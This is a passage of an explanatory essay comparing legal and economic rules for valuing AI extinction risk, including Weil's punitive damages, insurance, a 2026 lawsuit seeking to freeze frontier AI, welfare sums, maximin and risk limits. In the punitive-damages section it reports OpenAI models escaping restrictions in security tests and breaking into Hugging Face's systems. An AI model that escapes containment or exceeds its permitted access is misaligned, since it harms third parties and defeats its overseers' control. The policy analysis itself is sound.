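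He concludes that cost-benefit analysis is little help in such cases. His conclusion is more convincing for colliders than for AI. At $5 million per life, Posner's collider is worth running only if the total risk is below about 1 in 75 million, and nobody can estimate the chance of a physical theory being wrong with that precision. Many estimates of AI risk are 1% or more. At the same value per life, the 1% risk in case C would cost $400 trillion, and a risk a hundred times smaller would still cost $4 trillion.

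### Damages for losses that money can't repair

Courts often have to set damages for losses that no sum could make up for, such as the death of a child. Cooter (2003), in *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses*, suggests using the Hand rule in reverse. The court starts with a precaution that most people consider reasonable and works out how large the loss must be to justify it:

damages = cost of the precaution / reduction in the probability of harm

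If a reasonable person would spend $100 to cut the chance of an accidental death by 1 in 10,000, the damages for a death are $100 × 10,000, or $1 million.

The value of a statistical life is calculated the same way, but Cooter doesn't claim that $1 million makes up for a death. Like Mishan, he prices the risk, not the loss. The damages are meant to make injurers treat risks to others as a reasonable person treats risks to everyone. He estimates that they would be several times the average American court award for a death in a car accident.

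The method works only for small risks, because Cooter too expects people to refuse any sum to accept a large one. He thinks that people who impose such large risks are usually grossly negligent or worse, and that the law should punish them. He mentions in passing that no amount of money may be worth even a very small risk of a war that destroys humanity, but adds that this risk "does not lead to tort suits".

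A court could also charge for the risk itself. Suppose a factory exposes 10,000 people to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. It could pay each of them $100 now, or $1 million for each death, with one death expected. Cooter shows that the two systems have the same effect if people can buy and sell insurance freely.

In case C, at the same price, a charge for the risk would be $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion in total, while a charge for the deaths would raise nothing. But negligence law generally requires an injury. As Johnson says, someone can drive carelessly all day and owe nothing if they don't hit anyone.

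### Making survivable accidents pay for catastrophes

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes that when an AI system causes a survivable accident, courts should add punitive damages for the much larger harm the system could have caused. Punitive damages are payments on top of compensation, usually meant to punish or deter. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he says the goal is for developers' expected payments to roughly equal the harm they expect to cause.

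In a simplified example, a new AI system has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of causing a survivable accident first. At Cooter's $1 million per death, extinction would cost $8 quadrillion, so its expected cost is $800 million. The developer will never pay for extinction itself, so the court has to collect that amount through the survivable accident. Because that accident has only a 10% chance of happening, the court sets punitive damages at ten times the expected cost, or $8 billion.

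Weil would allow such damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. A chatbot's misquoting of a shop's refund policy would not qualify, but a break-in from July 2026 might. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, recounts how OpenAI's models got around restrictions during internal security tests, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Better containment would have prevented this and might also stop a more dangerous system.

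The damages quickly become too large for anyone to pay:

| Chance of extinction | Cost of the risk | Punitive damages if an accident has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $800 million | $8 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $80 billion | $800 billion |
| 1 in 100 (case C) | $80 trillion | $800 trillion |

In the second row, a developer with $500 billion would expect to lose at most 10% of that, or $50 billion, although the risk costs $80 billion. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil notes that compensation for a million deaths would bankrupt a developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. After that, the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get. He therefore argues for punitive damages, but the developer's assets limit those too when the risk is large.

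There may also be no warning accident. An AI system might behave well until it can kill everyone, and the developer would never pay anything. Or the developer might prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In the first row, cutting the chance of an accident from 10% to 1% would reduce the expected damages from $800 million to $80 million, even if the danger to humanity stayed the same. The court could offset this by raising the award to $80 billion, if the developer had that much.

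Weil accepts that developers might remove the warnings and leave the danger, so he wants the formula to depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked. This would help courts choose the right accidents, but an accident would still have to happen first. Courts would also need to estimate the chance of extinction, and an estimate 100 times too high would make the award 100 times too large. Johnson's complaint about Posner's guesses applies here too.

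Weil would make developers pay even if they had been careful. This would need changes in the law. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, American law requires proof of negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) because he thinks liability deals directly with the core problem. But a regulator can act before an accident happens.

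Punitive damages also wouldn't compensate most of the people at risk. The $8 billion would normally go to whoever the accident hurt, while the risk of extinction fell on everyone. If the money were divided equally among everyone, each person would get $1.

### What insurers can cover

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would propose that the required cover increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

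Compulsory insurance works well for accidents the insurer can afford to cover. If a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, its insurer must charge at least $100 million a year to break even. The developer pays before anything goes wrong, and victims receive their money even if the developer is bankrupt. If safety work halves the risk, the premium can fall by $50 million, which gives the insurer a reason to inspect the developer's safety measures and the developer a reason to improve them.

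A risk of extinction adds nothing to the premium, because the insurer would not survive to pay a claim. An insurer that cares only about profit has no reason to charge more for the 20% risk in case D than for the 1% risk in case C. A government could order insurers to charge more, but the extra payment would be a tax, and no victim could claim it.

Disasters that leave most people alive can also be too large to insure. At $1 million per death, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $1 trillion. A government could promise to cover losses beyond what private insurers can afford, but taxpayers would then bear part of the developer's risk.

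Insurance could do more if it covered Weil's punitive damages. In the first row of the table, an insurer would face a 10% chance of an $8 billion claim and would have to charge at least $800 million. The developer would then pay for the risk of extinction in advance, even though the insurer would only pay for the accident. The insurer would still need enough money to cover the claim, and California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, doesn't let companies insure against punitive damages.

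### Asking a court to stop the work

Plaintiffs can instead ask a court to prevent the harm. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Hetzscholdt, they want the court to forbid the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on that date. They also want to stop AI systems from independently researching more capable AI.

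The nonprofits rely mainly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the public's health or enjoyment.

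Advocacy groups can claim an injury of their own before a catastrophe happens. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say threats from AI have forced them to divert resources from other work. This loss is tiny compared with extinction, but it gives the court living plaintiffs who say they have already been harmed.

The nonprofits' case is stronger than the collider lawsuits in some ways. The defendants are companies with no treaty immunity, and their systems have already caused harm outside the laboratory. CERN's scientists insisted that their machine was safe, but the nonprofits can quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2025 that there was about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Even a judge who can't assess the science can consider a warning from someone with a financial interest in continuing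 the work.

The order they want is much broader than a ban on digging beside one railway. In 1892 a New York court refused to stop blasting that had already damaged a neighbour's property, because treating all blasting as unlawful would have ended public improvements in the city. The court invited the neighbour to return with better evidence. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems substantial but thinks it will be much harder to show that the law allows a court to halt a whole category of technology. An order against these five companies wouldn't bind developers elsewhere.

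By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request was pending. Eight other states want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

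## Which other rules can rank these risks?

Weil's formula for punitive damages needs a finite figure for how bad extinction would be. The after-the-fact compensation test gives only infinity, and the before-the-fact test can also give infinity if one person is rich enough. Other rules either set a finite figure explicitly or don't use one.

### Adding up wellbeing

The simplest social welfare function adds up everyone's wellbeing. To allow for risk, an analyst multiplies the total in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and sums the results. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh allows for extinction by multiplying each year's wellbeing by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards.

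Jones's function 7 − 1/c, with death at zero, supplies the numbers. An average consumer has a utility of 6 today and 6.33 with 50% more consumption. Multiplying by the chance of being alive gives:

- No AI: 6
- Cases B and C: 0.99 × 6.33 = 6.27
- Case D: 0.80 × 6.33 = 5.07

Cases B and C are equally good and better than no AI, while case D is much worse. The function 6 + log c gives the same order, with 6.34 for B and C and 5.12 for D. A few rich people can't block case C either, because someone who consumes $800,000 a year loses about 0.05 from it, while an average consumer gains 0.27.

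This method also ranks an outcome higher if the winners actually pay the losers. In case A, the ten workers who lose their jobs fall to 2.67, counting both the lost pay and the lost work, and the other 90 rise to 6.39. The average is 6.02, barely better than with no AI. If the 90 pay the ten what the ten ask, the average rises to 6.30. Case A passes the compensation test equally well whether or not the 90 pay.

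Case E depends on how much people mind losing control. Suppose everyone gets an equal share of the gain. If income would have to triple to make up for the loss of control, average utility falls to 5.67, which is worse than no AI. If a quarter more income would be enough, average utility rises to 6.13.

All of this assumes that one unit of utility is worth the same to everybody, the kind of comparison Kaldor and Hicks designed their test to avoid.

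### A common unit

Broome would make the comparison openly, by finding a good that benefits everyone about equally and measuring other things in it. He chooses a year of healthy life. A year comes closer to an equal benefit than a whole life does, because a longer life is better than a shorter one, and he specifies good health because a healthy year is better than a year of illness.

The analyst finds out what each person would pay for a healthy year and uses that to convert their other gains and losses into healthy years. Suppose Dives would pay $1 million for a healthy year and Lazarus would pay $1,000. If the better view is worth $5,000 to Dives, he gains about two days of healthy life. If the move costs Lazarus $2,000, he loses two years. Evicting Lazarus passes the compensation test by $3,000, but by Broome's measure it does far more harm than good.

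In practice, Broome would work with averages for whole countries. He suggests that the price of a healthy year rises by about 1.4% when income rises by 1%. A dollar then does about 66 times as much good in Bangladesh as in Switzerland, where people are about 20 times richer.

We can measure all five cases in years of healthy life. On Jones's numbers, for an average person with 40 years left, cases B and C are each worth about 1.8 extra years, and case D amounts to a loss of about 6.2 years.

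Broome accepts that a healthy year is an imperfect unit. It is probably somewhat better for a rich person than for a poor one, since surveys find that people in richer countries are happier. But happiness rises much more slowly than income, so he thinks treating every dollar as equally valuable is a far worse mistake than treating every healthy year that way.

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and James Hammitt object that the unit is unfair to people with short lives. Such people tend to value extra years highly compared with other goods, so if every year counts the same, their other goods count for less. Broome replies that the unfairness is in their short lives, and that the remedy is redistribution, not a different unit. He treats fairness as a separate consideration that can outweigh the total. If doctors can save only one of two patients, and bad luck would leave one of them in poor health,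 saving the healthier one does more good, but it may be right to draw lots.

### Dying together or separately

Jones suspected that many people see a difference between cases B and C that a simple sum of living people's wellbeing can't reflect. Two common concerns do distinguish the cases, but rank them in opposite orders.

Some people especially want to avoid losing many lives at once. Keeney (1980) gave an early definition of this aversion to catastrophe in *Equity and Public Risk*. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) define it in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* as preferring a narrower spread in the number of deaths when the expected number is the same. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson imagines a remote village with two doctors. A 50% chance that both die has the same expected number of deaths as the certain death of one, but it could leave the village with no doctor. Under catastrophe aversion,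 case B is better than case C.

Other people care more about equal outcomes, which favours case C because everyone shares the same fate.

We can build either concern into the sum with square roots, which give extra weight to low scores. To penalise catastrophes, we take the square root of average wellbeing in each outcome, average the results weighted by probability, and square the answer. To penalise inequality, we take the square root of each person's wellbeing, average across the people in each outcome, square that average, and then average across outcomes.

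| Method | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 6.27 | 6.27 | 5.07 |
| Extra weight on catastrophes | 6.27 | 6.21 | 4.05 |
| Extra weight on equal outcomes | 6.21 | 6.27 | 5.07 |

Giving extra weight to catastrophes can override what everyone would choose for themselves. A project with the same gains as case C that was certain to kill 1.5% of people, chosen at random, would score 6.24. The weighted method therefore ranks this project above case C, even though each person's risk of death would be 1.5% instead of 1%.

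Extinction also ends humanity's future, an important loss that people's own risks leave out. A defender of using a square root of present wellbeing could point to this omission, but that square root has no particular connection to the number of future lives lost. It would be clearer to count those lives directly. With 100 trillion future lives at stake, the average loss is a trillion lives in case C, but only 80 million in case B if the population recovers.

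Keeney showed that aversion to catastrophe also conflicts with spreading risk evenly. Suppose Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe. If they share the danger equally, so that each has an independent 50% risk, there is a 25% chance that both die. Anyone who prefers this arrangement, and judges risks only by the number of deaths, must prefer a wider spread in that number. The same preference favours case C over case B, even though everyone already faces an equal risk in both.

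*Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) points out that Keeney's result assumes independent risks. If Ann and Bob draw lots instead, each has a 50% risk and exactly one of them dies. Case B is a lottery of this kind, so people face equal chances and the number of deaths varies as little as possible, though the outcomes are still unequal.

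Surveys offer little support for giving catastrophes extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices about other people's lives. In 13 of them, people mostly preferred the option whose possible death tolls varied more. In three they preferred the option whose death tolls varied less, and three were mixed. In a survey about the London Underground, 67% of people thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse.

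One of the exceptions is close to case B. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked people to choose between the certain death of one unidentified person in a group and the same independent risk of death for each member. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of 118 people chose the certain death, but in a later study 42 of 53 preferred the gamble.

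Most of these studies involved fewer than 1,000 lives, so they provide little evidence about extinction. People may also fail to grasp large numbers. Rheinberger and Treich describe evidence that each additional death affects people less as the total grows. This would lead people to underrate a catastrophe even if they believed every life mattered equally.

### An infinite price for safety

A social welfare function can also produce infinite values. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) asked how much people should give up today to guarantee a little extra consumption in about two centuries. The answer depends on how little people might have by then, because an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has less.

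Suppose each tenfold fall in consumption is ten times less likely than the one before, and relative risk aversion is 2:

| Future consumption | Chance | Value of an extra dollar, compared with today | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of today's | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times | 0.1 |
| A hundredth | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 times | 1 |
| A thousandth | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million times | 10 |

The last column keeps growing, so the total is infinite. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" covers fat-tailed risks, in which the chance of an extreme outcome shrinks slowly as the outcome gets worse. In his model, that chance shrinks even more slowly than in this table.

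He thought that such risks were hard to rule out because people must estimate the range of possible outcomes from limited evidence. If they knew how widely outcomes vary, they might be able to treat extreme ones as negligible. Because they are unsure, they must treat extreme outcomes as more likely, and no finite amount of data completely removes that uncertainty.

Weitzman got a finite answer by assuming a level of consumption below which civilisation ends. He derived it from λ, the value of civilisation's survival to each person, measured in multiples of their consumption. With relative risk aversion of 2, the level is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. If λ is 100, a figure based on the value of a statistical life, civilisation ends when consumption falls to about 1% of today's, and if λ is 1,000, at about 0.1%. Weitzman thought λ was presumably much higher than 100, but had no way to measure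 it. The price of safety rises without limit as λ does.

Cases C and D specify the chance of extinction, so the shape of the tail doesn't matter, but the value of survival still does. A finite loss from extinction counts 20 times as heavily in case D as in case C, while an infinite loss makes the two cases tie, as they do when we take the expected cost under Broome's after-the-fact test.

Nordhaus's *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Millner's *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) examined this and other replies and found some much stronger than others.

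Several critics note that an infinite price for the first unit of safety doesn't mean people should spend everything. Once they have set something aside for the future, people living then would be less desperate, so the next unit is worth less. Millner answers that this argument holds only if the savings are certain to reach future people. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to receive them.

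Other critics argue that physics limits how far the climate can warm by any given date. Millner thinks that this may be true of temperature but that consumption could still fall to zero. Any chance of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite if relative risk aversion is at least 1.

He finds the utility function a more convincing source of the problem. Economists chose the standard function partly for convenience, and it makes the loss grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the loss has a limit, the infinity disappears, and sufficiently unlikely disasters no longer decide which of two policies is better. Jones limits the loss by setting death at zero.

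Even then, society's total loss can be infinite while every individual's loss is finite. Millner gives an example in which a small number of extremely risk-averse people dominate the sum. Nordhaus had argued that people don't place infinite value on safety, since spending on asteroid defence is modest. Millner replies that small groups make such spending decisions and are unlikely to include the most risk-averse people.

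### Judging by the worst outcome

Maximin ranks options by their worst possible outcomes and chooses the one whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities. Stefánsson considers it for cases like AI, where experts who give a probability of extinction would readily admit they are guessing.

Maximin rejects cases C and D but can't rank one above the other, because the worst outcome of each is extinction. It would treat a one in a trillion chance of extinction the same way. Case B has only one outcome, in which 80 million people die and the rest are richer. If we judge outcomes by average wellbeing, maximin approves those certain deaths but rejects even a tiny chance that everyone dies. If we judge them by the worst-off person instead, B, C and D tie, because somebody dies in the worst outcome of each.

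Avoiding AI doesn't rule out extinction either, since an asteroid could still kill everyone. If every option could end in extinction, maximin ranks them equally.

Cass Sunstein thinks maximin is usually a bad rule for governments. He finds it most reasonable when officials can't assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and preventing that outcome doesn't require giving up very large benefits. Cases C and D come with probabilities, so they don't meet the first condition. Real AI may meet the first condition, but it may fail the third if it could also greatly lengthen people's lives.

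Stefánsson describes a milder rule for people who know only a range of probabilities. They choose the option whose lowest expected utility across that range is highest. Suppose the risk in case C is between 0.1% and 3%. At 3%, the project's expected utility is 6.14, compared with 6 for no AI, so the rule favours the project. If the range extends to 10%, the project's lowest expected utility falls to 5.70 and the rule rejects it. This rule can distinguish C from D, but whoever gives the highest credible estimate of the risk has a lot of influence over the result.

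### A limit on the risk

A government could forbid any project whose risk is above a fixed limit. Rheinberger and Treich describe two kinds of limit that regulators already use. One caps each person's chance of dying, and it treats cases B and C alike because everyone faces a 1% risk in both. The other caps how often accidents of a given size may happen. If the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths, case C exceeds the limit by 100 times as much as case B does. Regulators discard the options that break the limit and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest.

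A limit that covers only extinction gives different results. At 2%, the figure Aaronson suggested for AI development as a whole, it allows cases B, C and E and forbids D. If the limit also covered permanent loss of control, it would forbid E.

The natural risk of extinction is a much lower benchmark. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) estimates that risk at roughly one in a billion per year, or one in 10 million per century. The risk in case C is 100,000 times higher.

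Any fixed limit ignores what people gain. A 2% limit would forbid a project that carried a 2.1% risk and cured every disease, but allow one that carried a 1.9% risk and made phones slightly cheaper. Developers could also get under the limit by dividing a dangerous project into parts. Case D, which carries a 20% risk, would pass if they split it into 12 stages with a risk of about 1.8% each. Stefánsson makes a similar point about chemicals, which may each carry a negligible risk even when their combined risk is not negligible.

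A limit on the total risk over a century would prevent the splitting. The objection that the limit ignores benefits is harder to answer, but ignoring them does keep developers from winning approval by promising larger benefits. The limit also doesn't require anyone to put a price on humanity's survival, although someone still has to choose how much risk to allow.

### Asking people

A government could ask people whether they accept the risk instead of choosing a number for everyone. It could require unanimity, which would give each person a veto, or only a majority. On Jones's numbers, selfish voters who consume less than about $194,000 a year would support case C, so it would easily win a majority. Those who consume more than about $13,300 a year would oppose case D, but poorer voters would support it, because a 50% rise in consumption is worth more to them. A worldwide majority vote could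 therefore approve even case D.

Majority rule doesn't protect the minority. If the government publishes the victims' names before the vote in case B, 99% of people can get rich by voting for the other 1% to die. Holding the vote before anyone knows the names avoids this, but brings back Broome's objection about exploiting ignorance. Case C creates no such minority, though about two billion children would face the risk without being able to vote on it. In case E, people could vote to give up their power to vote again.

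Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue for more democratic decisions because people disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. One influential definition counts a peaceful, sustainable society that stopped developing technology as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They also point out that much of the field relies on adding up wellbeing across all possible lives, while fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey judged actions purely by their consequences.

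People's answers can depend heavily on wording. In an experiment that Rheinberger and Treich describe, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone but would otherwise save nobody. When they described the results as lives saved, 72% of people chose the certain option, but when they described the same results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. Cremer and Kemp want deliberation as well as surveys, and deliberation would at least let people compare the two descriptions before they decide.

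In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The proposal combines a safety requirement with an agreement rule. Case C could win a vote and still fail the safety requirement, since few scientists would call a 1% chance of killing everyone safe.

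The statement doesn't specify how much public support is enough or how to measure it across countries, and Bostrom would add that people die during the wait. Its supporters can reply that a ban, unlike extinction, is reversible.

### The rules side by side

The table compares each case with not building AI. It assumes that everyone starts with average consumption, has Jones's utility function 7 − 1/c and cares only about themselves. It also assumes no other risk of extinction. "Depends" means that the result for case E depends on how much people value self-government.

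| Rule | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D | Case E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation test, before the fact | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Depends |
| Compensation test, after the fact | Passes | Fails | 1% chance of failing | 20% chance of failing | Depends |
| Adding up wellbeing | Passes | Passes, ties with C | Passes, ties with B | Fails | Depends |
| Extra weight on catastrophes | Passes | Passes, ranks above C | Passes, ranks below B | Fails | Depends |
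| Extra weight on equal outcomes | Fails unless the winners pay the losers | Passes, ranks below C | Passes, ranks above B | Fails | Depends |
| Infinite loss from extinction | Passes | Passes | Fails, ties with D | Fails, ties with C | Depends |
| Maximin, by average wellbeing | Passes | Passes | Fails, ties with D | Fails, ties with C | Depends |
| 2% limit on extinction risk | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes unless the limit covers loss of control |
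| Majority vote before anyone knows who will lose | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Depends |
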